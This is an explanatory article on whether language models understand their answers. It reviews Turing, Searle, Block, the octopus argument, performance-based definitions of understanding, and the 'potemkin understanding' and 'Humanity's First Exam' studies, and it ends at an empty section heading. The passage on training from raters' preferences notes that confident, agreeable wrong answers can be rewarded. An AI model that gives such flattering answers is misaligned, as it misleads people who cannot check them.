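# Can people tell whether AI systems understand the answers they give?

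## What it means for a machine to understand an answer, and why people try to judge it

Since about the time of the first electronic computers, philosophers and computer scientists have disputed whether a computer that gives sensible answers understands what they are about, and what would count as understanding. The dispute became a practical matter when language models came into daily use. A language model is an AI system that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask these systems about their symptoms, contracts and homework, and often cannot check the answers. They decide how far to trust a system partly by whether it seems to understand.

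### Correctness, understanding and what a judge can tell

It is easy to confuse three questions about an answer: whether it is correct, whether the system that gave it understands it, and whether a judge (the person who assesses the answer) can tell either. A student who has memorised the answer key can give correct answers without understanding them, and a physicist who understands falling bodies can still get an answer wrong by dropping a factor of two. An examiner who sees only one sheet of paper from each may wrongly conclude that the student understands more.

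Verification means establishing whether a particular answer is correct, regardless of whether the system understands it. It often takes much less work than producing the answer. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 and 97 do so takes one multiplication. A Sudoku solution is also easier to check than to find, and many programming tasks can be checked by running the program. Many other answers are harder to check. To know what a summary has left out, a reader must go through the whole document. To confirm that no exception to a contract clause applies, a lawyer has to repeat the search for exceptions. It may take years to learn whether a treatment plan works, and a fluent but wrong argument can take longer to refute than to write.

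People cannot check every answer an AI system gives, so they have to decide whether to trust unchecked answers based on the ones they have checked. Understanding would justify that trust. If a system understands how the kidneys clear a drug, its correct answer about one patient's dose is a reason to expect a correct answer about the next patient, even one with unusual test results. There is no such reason if the system has only matched a familiar phrase to a familiar number.

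In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues accept that when an AI system is a tool, performance may be what people should care about, with understanding only a means to it. Nobody asks whether a pocket calculator understands long division, as long as its answers are correct. But a calculator has a narrow job, and its makers know exactly how it does it. A language model accepts any question, and a good record on some questions supports trust only on similar ones. It is hard to say how similar they must be. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. A human candidate with that score can usually do much else that lawyers do, which is why the exam is useful. Nobody has shown that the same inference holds for a machine, and if it doesn't,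 a high score is not a good reason to trust the machine with other legal work.

### Two systems that predict a fall

Chen and colleagues sort existing definitions of understanding rather than defend a single one, and insist that a claim that "S understands T" should specify both the system and the target. They also separate what constitutes understanding from what is evidence of it. Two scientists can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system understands, because one thinks the results constitute understanding and the other thinks they are only evidence of it.

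Their main illustration is a pair of imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of distances observed in the past. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *d* is the distance, *t* the time and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, it predicts 19.6 metres for a two-second fall. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, while the observations in the table reflect it. Which system better understands falling objects?

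On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. LOOK-UP's score is seven points higher, but most people who hold such an account also care about how a system handles new and altered questions. Suppose someone asks about a fall of 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table. EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing, which reverses the ranking without anyone having to examine the inside of either system. It is still hard to decide how much ability to infer from a finite set of trials. EQUATION's answers might show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. A high score is also weaker evidence of ability beyond a particular test once developers have optimised the system for that test.

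On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or procedures. By this standard, EQUATION understands better than LOOK-UP even on inputs where the two give identical answers, because it represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP only lists instances. It is difficult to say which internal properties matter and to find them. For instance, researchers found a system that predicted taxi routes well from an internal map that included impossible streets. Having the right structure is also not enough. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and most of us would hesitate to say that he understands the law.

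Either account can add two requirements. The first is that the system must have acquired its abilities or representations through a suitable causal connection with the thing in question. If LOOK-UP's table was built from real measurements, the system has a direct tie to real falling objects, including the effects of air, and might deserve credit for understanding something narrow. Chen and colleagues do not say how EQUATION was made, but its accuracy suggests that measurements shaped it at some point, and its formula would support a broader attribution, perhaps of understanding gravity itself. The second requirement is experience. Plausibly, nobody fully understands a grieving friend without some feeling of what grief is like. For falling objects, this requirement gives no obvious ranking of the systems, and there is no accepted way to measure experience.

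A machine's ability and internal structure are the most useful things to know about when deciding whether to rely on its next prediction. Its history and experience matter more when it is supposed to be a companion or a therapist.

### Turing, Searle and Block

The ability-based tradition in computing goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance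 of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing wrote about thinking, but one passage bears directly on understanding. He pointed out that examiners already play a version of the game, the *viva voce* or oral examination, to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, rather than a special one. Each question changes the problem slightly, so a stock answer prepared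 for the previous one is no help. Asking LOOK-UP about 2.5 seconds works the same way.

Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it loses the imitation game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone whose machine plays well. The game can therefore provide good evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it doesn't.

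The best-known attack on this approach came thirty years later, in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer that he did not eat it, even though that isn't in the story, and some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. To argue against this, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything the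 computer does when it runs the program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

Searle had tried the argument out on several audiences and printed their replies with his own answers. The most popular reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. A defender can say that his head now holds two systems, one of which understands Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only reason to believe in the second system is that the answers are good. The same charge seems to apply to Searle, because the man can report only what he himself understands, and the dispute is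 about whether anything else in him understands Chinese.

Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would connect with the world. Searle replied that some of the symbols reaching him might come from a camera without his knowing it, and he would still be matching shapes. Another proposal was to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle compared this to a man opening and closing valves in a vast set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He said the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding. If the robot and the simulated brain were combined with fully human behaviour, Searle agreed that people would rationally credit the machine with a mind, but only until they learned that a formal program was producing the behaviour. Some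 objected that we know other *people* understand only from their behaviour. He answered that he was asking what we attribute to them, not how we know it. He also accepted that engineers might one day build devices with the brain's causal powers, since he thought that brains are machines that think and that other materials might work as well, but he denied that the right program is sufficient by itself.

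Searle stipulated that the answers from his Chinese room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If he is right that the room lacks understanding, a judge outside could not detect this, and would not be harmed by it because the answers are just as reliable. For people deciding whether to trust an answer, the practical worry is a different sort of system, one that answers like someone who understands on every question tried so far but fails to do so on later questions.

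In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Block describes a machine that makes a clearer case against judging understanding by behaviour. He writes about intelligence, meaning the possession of thought or reason. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. Suppose that a large team of programmers lists every one in which at least one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what a particular person would say. The machine stores this list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and the process repeats. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block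 says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the intelligence behind its replies is the programmers'.

Block thought this was not just a new definition of intelligence, and offered the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. People admire Jones until they hear how he does it, and they don't feel that anyone has changed the meaning of a word. Block also didn't require machines to work as people do. He was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles, and ruled out only certain kinds of process, such as searching a list of finished conversations. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his diagnosis. It argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that the machine lacks intelligence, and that its inner workings are irrelevant.

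No physical device could store Block's list, so a real system that copes with a great variety of unforeseen questions must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up answers. Good answers to varied questions are therefore still decent evidence of understanding, even if Block is right that understanding can't just be the ability to give them.

### Whether text alone can give meaning

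The more recent version of the dispute depends on how developers make language models. They give the model passages from an enormous collection of text, and for each passage the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Because plausible continuations depend on grammar, facts and sometimes reasoning, the model learns a good deal of each.

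After this stage, a system has been trained only to continue text, so developers train it further to answer questions. They use sample answers, problems whose solutions a computer can check, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last method, human raters compare several answers to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers usually train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Raters can reward only answers that look right to them. Most of these are right, but a confident, agreeable wrong answer can also win, and the method becomes less reliable as answers draw on more knowledge than the raters have. Training on raters' preferences also directly shapes the impressions people would use to judge whether a system understands.

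In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) address only the first stage. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. They define meaning as a relation, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs that match each expression *e* with a communicative intent *i* that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to recover *i* from *e*. Communicative intents concern things outside language, and a text corpus contains only expressions. They therefore argue that a system trained on form alone never encounters the intents, however much text it is given.

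Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that can converse without knowing what words refer to. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it can get by with replying "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus cannot help. A had supplied whatever sense A found in the earlier replies. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, responded "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

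The usable advice that current models give about bears does not directly refute the argument, because developers no longer train them on text prediction alone, and Bender and Koller explicitly exempted systems whose training data includes more than form. Photographs paired with text would count, and so might the tests that programmers write alongside their code, which pair a program's inputs with its expected outputs. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that one can't predict from the argument alone how a model will perform on tasks that take place entirely in language. Bender and Koller came close to admitting this when they discussed translation systems trained on unpaired texts in two languages. They wrote that if those systems ever matched ones trained on real translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else accurate translation might not require understanding.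 In the second case, a judge who found the translations excellent would have learned nothing about understanding, but someone who needed a translation could still rely on them.

Critics reject the premise that meaning has to come from outside language. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) point out that many meaningful terms, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing one could point at. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by pointing at examples, since people would still recognise a stamp that was made of glass, was larger than a house or existed only online. It would be a stamp because of its place among other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. If meaning lies in relations of this kind, then text carries a lot of it, since people with those concepts wrote the text. On this view, the octopus lacks part of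 the meaning of "coconut", much as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the meaning of "water". Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one cannot tell what a system means from its training data and has to examine how its internal states relate to one another, which makes theirs a model-based view.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that reference matters and argue that models may have it already. Their example is Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false *about Peano*, although he could not tell Peano from Gödel. His word refers to Peano because a chain of use connects it, through other speakers, to Peano himself. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not have said anything.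 The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history as Luke's sentence, so the question becomes whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think there is a reasonable case that it does, but don't claim to have settled the question. Even if they are right, this would not show that a model's answers can be trusted, since Luke refers to Peano but is wrong about him and would be a poor source on him.

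Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. If meaning is only reference, a text-trained model's representations are meaningless unless text supplies reference indirectly; if sense counts too, they can carry some meaning. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly separates structural knowledge, which can be learned from text alone, from the ability to act in the world, which cannot. Part of the question can be tested, however. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) builds on a mathematical proof about "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression denotes the same thing in every context. The proof shows that a learner can emulate the meaning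 of such a language if it can find out which expressions are equivalent, and the paper's experiments show that language models do this in practice. English is not strongly transparent, so the octopus argument may still hold for it.

### Understanding as a passing grade

The computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham grew frustrated with arguments in which one person asserts that understanding requires a model of the world, another asserts that it doesn't, and the discussion goes no further. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) proposes to define understanding by performance, precisely enough that someone could test for it.

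Their definition starts from a scope, which is a set of questions together with a probability for each, reflecting how common or important it is. Every answer receives a score between 0 and 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as "ridiculous". A system understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- its average score over the scope is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a randomly drawn question is below some tiny limit, for example 0.001.

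"I don't know" is allowed as an answer, and its score depends on the question. It would score poorly for 1 + 1 and very highly for a problem that nobody has solved. The condition on ridiculous answers reflects how we commonly judge people. We forgive an expert's mistakes, but certain blunders make us doubt that the person ever understood the subject. Language models are known for a related failing, in which they can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

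Whether a system passes depends heavily on the scope. LOOK-UP may pass if the scope is limited to the times in its table and near misses earn partial marks, but it fails if the scope includes all times. Block's machine would pass for any scope that fits into an hour of typing. Leyton-Brown and Shoham have to accept this result, and they do so openly, on the pragmatist principle that a difference with no observable consequences is no difference.

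An examiner can't ask every question in an interesting scope, so they must work out how many random questions are enough. If they accept a 5% risk of a wrong verdict, an average score of 0.9 over 100 questions shows only that the system's true average is probably above 0.81. About 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average. Ridiculous answers are rare, so testing for them takes more questions. For a system to have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, its rate of such answers must be about 1 in 2,000 or lower. If it gives none in *n* questions, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. With none in 1,000 questions, the limit is 3 in 1,000, which is too high. With none in 10,000, it is 3 in 10,000, which is low enough. At ten dollars for each human assessment, the 10,000-question test costs $100,000, and the examiner has to repeat it whenever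 the developer retrains the model.

Explanations could reduce the amount of testing needed. If a system gives the procedure it used to multiply two numbers, the examiner can credit it with every multiplication that the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham state that this depends on two assumptions: that the system really used the procedure it gave, and that it would use it every time. In 2024 they concluded that language models understood no domain of any size, because absurd answers were still too frequent. That finding applied to the models of the time, and later models could meet the definition. Whatever the model, informal judgement seems unreliable, because someone who has read a dozen good answers has almost no information about how often the model says something absurd.

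### Errors in both directions

The first well-known warning about how people judge a machine's understanding came from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. As Block describes it, the program looked for key words in whatever the user typed and responded to the highest-ranked one. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" would bring up a stock response about fathers, such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It also swapped "you" and "I" to turn remarks into questions, and stored sentences containing "my" to bring up again when it had nothing better. If all else failed, it used a list of last resorts. Although a version of the program fits into two hundred lines of code, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. ELIZA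 rarely fooled anyone for long who set out to probe it, but most users did not set out to do so. Bender and Koller observe that people attribute meaning and even intelligence to agents they know are artificial.

The opposite error is to deny that a system has a competence because of how it works. Turing noticed this in 1950. When people learn how a machine does something they had thought impossible for machines, they are unimpressed, because a mechanical method strikes them as "really rather base". People often dismiss language models in this way by saying that a model "only predicts the next word". That is a fair description of the first stage of training, but it leaves open what a system has to compute in order to predict well. Block, who thought that inner workings do matter, also expected human judges to make this mistake and reject some intelligent machines merely for a "machinish" style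 of thought. He also saw that a judge's verdict would vary with the judge's own suspicion and knowledge of machines. A person can even make both errors about the same system, by crediting it with understanding after a pleasant conversation and withdrawing the credit after reading how it works, without ever testing it with an altered question.

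## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

Schools test understanding with exams, and AI developers use the same exams to test their models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that when a model does well on a set of mathematics questions, researchers mostly report that it can do mathematics. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what would have to be true of models for that inference to be sound, and then tested whether it was true of seven models.

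### Why a short exam works on people

An exam covers only a tiny part of any concept. Somebody who understands what a haiku is could classify any poem, but an examiner asks only for a definition and perhaps an example or two. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this is enough to test people, because they misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and do so consistently. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

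In the formal version, *X* is the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might hold, so each member other than *f*\* is a possible human misunderstanding. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* ⊆ *X* such that, if *f* belongs to *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*. A person can therefore answer all the keystone questions correctly only if they understand the concept.

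Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: correctly (5-7-5 syllables), as 5-8-5, or as any three-line poem. An examiner shows them a 5-7-5 poem and a 4-6-4 poem. People with the 5-8-5 interpretation wrongly reject the first, and those who accept any three lines wrongly accept the second. Only people with the correct interpretation get both right, so the two poems together are a keystone, though neither is enough alone.

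A system that counts syllables correctly but rejects every poem that mentions rain would pass a test on the same two poems if neither mentions rain. It would still wrongly reject the many haikus that do. The examiner had no reason to test for this error, since no person thinks that way. Mancoridis and colleagues call each question that such a system gets wrong a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

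If *F*ₗ is the set of interpretations that a language model might hold, a keystone designed for people is a valid test of models when *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. The argument needs only the weaker condition that every misunderstanding a model might have is also one that a person might have, because mistakes that only people make don't weaken the test. An exam might catch a model's odd misunderstandings by luck, but unless this condition holds, the examiner has no guarantee that it will. A single potemkin shows that the keystone failed for that model. Even without the condition, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same source. The condition is needed to draw conclusions from the exam about anything else, as people do when they hear that GPT-4 did well on the bar exam.

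### What the seven models got wrong

The main example in Mancoridis and colleagues' paper comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o supplied "soft". When asked, it recognised that the two words don't rhyme. The other two lines ended in "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched its word to the wrong lines. In another example, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then failed to give a possible length for the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, where any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

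To find out how common this was, the researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The seven models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. A correct definition served as the keystone. Each model defined every concept, the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, and the models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

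- **Classifying.** The model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model produced an instance under extra constraints, such as a text about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
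- **Editing.** The model filled a gap or changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept, or stopped being one.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The potemkin rate measures how often a model misapplied concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

The 0.55 is easy to misread. Someone who guesses on yes/no questions gets half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions, which gives pure guessing a rate of 1. The formula is 2 × (1 − accuracy), and a rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. They did not double the rates for generating and editing, where 0.40 means that 40% of the answers were wrong. (The conference proceedings print 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the seven models' individual rates are the same there, and they average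 0.55.)

Results varied widely around these averages. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate a game theory example, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed to generate or edit an example of a bias. Each of these generation results is based on about ten answers. The game theory prompts were also demanding. One required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse. A student who understood Pareto optimality well might still get that wrong on the first attempt. The bias questions have a different weakness, because the "correct" label was the majority opinion of three experts about a stranger's Reddit post.

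A correct definition might be too weak a test of understanding. Few teachers would conclude that a student understands the quadratic formula before seeing the student use it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter tests, which also required some correct classifications, and measured how often a model that passed could answer ten more questions correctly. The rate was 0.19 when the test was only a definition and 0.40 when it included four classifications. They call this gain modest, but the rate roughly doubled, and ten correct answers is a high bar. A model with a 72.5% chance of getting each question right, whatever the concept, would get ten in a row only about 4% of the time. So the models probably understood some concepts well and others poorly, and a few classification questions helped to tell which.

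### Asking the models to mark their own work

A model that misapplies a concept might have a wrong but settled idea of it, like the student with the 5-8-5 haikus, or it might have no settled idea at all. To find out which, the researchers had nine models (the original seven and two more from OpenAI) write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether they were instances. A model with a consistent misunderstanding would classify its examples the same way both times. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, did so in 2% or fewer. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept, but this fits GPT-4o much better than the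 reasoning models.

Another procedure does not need expert labels. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and grade its answers in a separate query. Because a model could look consistent by approving everything, they also had it write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases.

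Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate at which a model marks its own answers as wrong as a lower bound on misunderstanding. Each time this happens, either the answer or the marking is wrong, and both are failures. The true rate of failure could be higher, because the measure misses cases in which a model approves its own wrong answer. In their example, a model made up a question about two people, one whose father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked that answer as wrong.

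But the disagreements may not all come from misunderstanding the concept. The grading instructions told the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so the model could reject an answer over an unrelated detail. Some questions that models write are ambiguous, and some "subtle errors" may not be errors. o3-mini also contradicted itself much more often here, in 33% of cases, than in the earlier results, where it judged its own examples and contradicted itself in under 2%. This may be partly because this procedure tests whether a model can spot an error that was planted to be hard to see.

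| Measure | Published figure | Plain error or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | 11% |
| Self-written questions | 0.62 | 31% |

### Whether people would do better

The argument rests on a claim about people, but the study did not give people the same tasks. Its appendix shows selected mistakes that the researchers think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. This omission is common among tests of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of such tests, recorded whether 451 papers gave human results for comparison, and 305 did not.

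A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and standard problems all the time, and pass exams without much understanding. Its author guesses that people would still make fewer errors than the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The post also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them. To correct for this, it mistakenly halves all three potemkin rates, though only the rate for classifying had been doubled.

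Research on teaching supports the objection about students. Asghari (2026) revisits a well-known case in *Surprises from mathematics education research*. Edwards had studied how undergraduates misuse definitions in calculus-like subjects. Ward, a mathematician working with Edwards, bet that his own algebra students would have fewer difficulties, or at least different ones, because "coset" has no everyday meaning to mislead them, unlike words such as "limit". He lost the bet, as his students had similar difficulties and no fewer of them.

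People are not always consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked people simple questions, such as where Chicago is relative to Ali if he faces the city and then turns right, and later repeated the questions each person got wrong. People's second answers matched their first only moderately well.

If people can recite a definition and then misapply it, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that does the same has not shown that it misunderstands in a way people don't. The rhyme example is better evidence, because the model explained the scheme, broke it and then recognised that the words don't rhyme. But people can also make a mistake and recognise it a minute later. The formal framework makes no allowance for such slips, because it counts an interpretation that differs from *f*\* on a single string as a misunderstanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's passing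 grade does tolerate ordinary errors. Keyon Vafa, one of the paper's authors, said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand.

None of this undermines the formal result, which covers only what follows if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The experiments make it likely that models of the time did, but without human results they can't show how much the models differed from people.

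Exams can also mislead because the model may have already seen the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that 13.8% of MMLU questions had leaked into training data. Rewording questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law. Memorisation does not explain every uneven result, though. In *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), every model tested on the Polish school-leaving exam in history scored at or above the 94th percentile of human candidates, but results varied widely by type of task. The models did worst on questions that needed culturally specific reasoning about the communist period, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised the answers.

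### The same gap in newer models

Later researchers have used other tests to look for the gap between stating a concept and using it. Several of these tests concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. A model may correctly say that a shopper can't know the crisps in a sealed tube are mouldy, and then predict that she will put the tube back. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found that models' accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on questions about behaviour and judgement than on direct questions about what someone knows. Extra training or worked examples closed part of the gap.

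*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for these failures: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or represents the relevant facts without connecting them to what it does. Models do better when a prompt tells them to think about other people's beliefs first, which favours the second explanation. If so, a potemkin may reflect how the question was asked more than what the model can do.

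Two tests from 2026 are closer to the original study, but their results differ. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. None of the 15 trials passed the combined test. Typically, a model named the altered law correctly and then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) used "trap" problems, which look like a standard problem but need a different method. The weakest of nine set-ups failed 36% of the traps whose standard version it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%. So better models make this kind of mistake much less often, at least where the laws of nature stay the same.

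### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large test uses only easy questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or following an odd formatting rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of these questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. The Google researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

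The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated a stricter measure, how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Small error rates compound quickly over sixteen answers, and Claude Opus 5.5, which was right 91% of the time on single tries, scored only 63% on whole families.

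These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of them had solved. Even on those, people were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries. If their errors were independent and the variants were as hard as the originals, people would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time, with one try at each. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday requests.

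Most of the remaining errors have little to do with concepts, since about 73% came from visual perception, such as misjudging where an arrow pointed or miscounting overlapping objects. A model that counts six keys on a ring of seven probably misperceived the keys rather than misunderstood the number. On the mathematical and rule-following families, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98% even on the strict measure. The 2025 rates are therefore out of date, but the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure the improvement, because Kelly and colleagues did not ask for definitions first.

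The pattern of errors also suggests slips more than missing concepts. When one of the twelve best models made errors in a family of four questions, it usually missed only one question and answered the other three correctly on every run. A model that lacked the concept would probably fail several. Extra reasoning also reduced errors. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on the mathematical and rule-following families fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, although the model and its training were the same. Models answered some questions incorrectly on all six runs and others on only some runs. No single function *f* can describe a model whose answer to the same question changes, so the 2025 framework would need probabilities to cover these cases.

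Kelly and colleagues nevertheless give the best evidence so far that models and people struggle with different types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of question. Models from different companies also shared some failures. 15 of the 18 models got one variant of a spatial question wrong, though they rarely failed the other three variants.

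In about 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. These errors are the closest in the exam to the potemkins described in 2025. People make similar mistakes too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

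An exam written for people can still measure how well a model answers questions of that kind, which has some value on an ability-based account of understanding. But exam writers choose questions based on what confuses students, and those questions are often easy for models (correlation −0.64).

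## How people predict where a model will succeed

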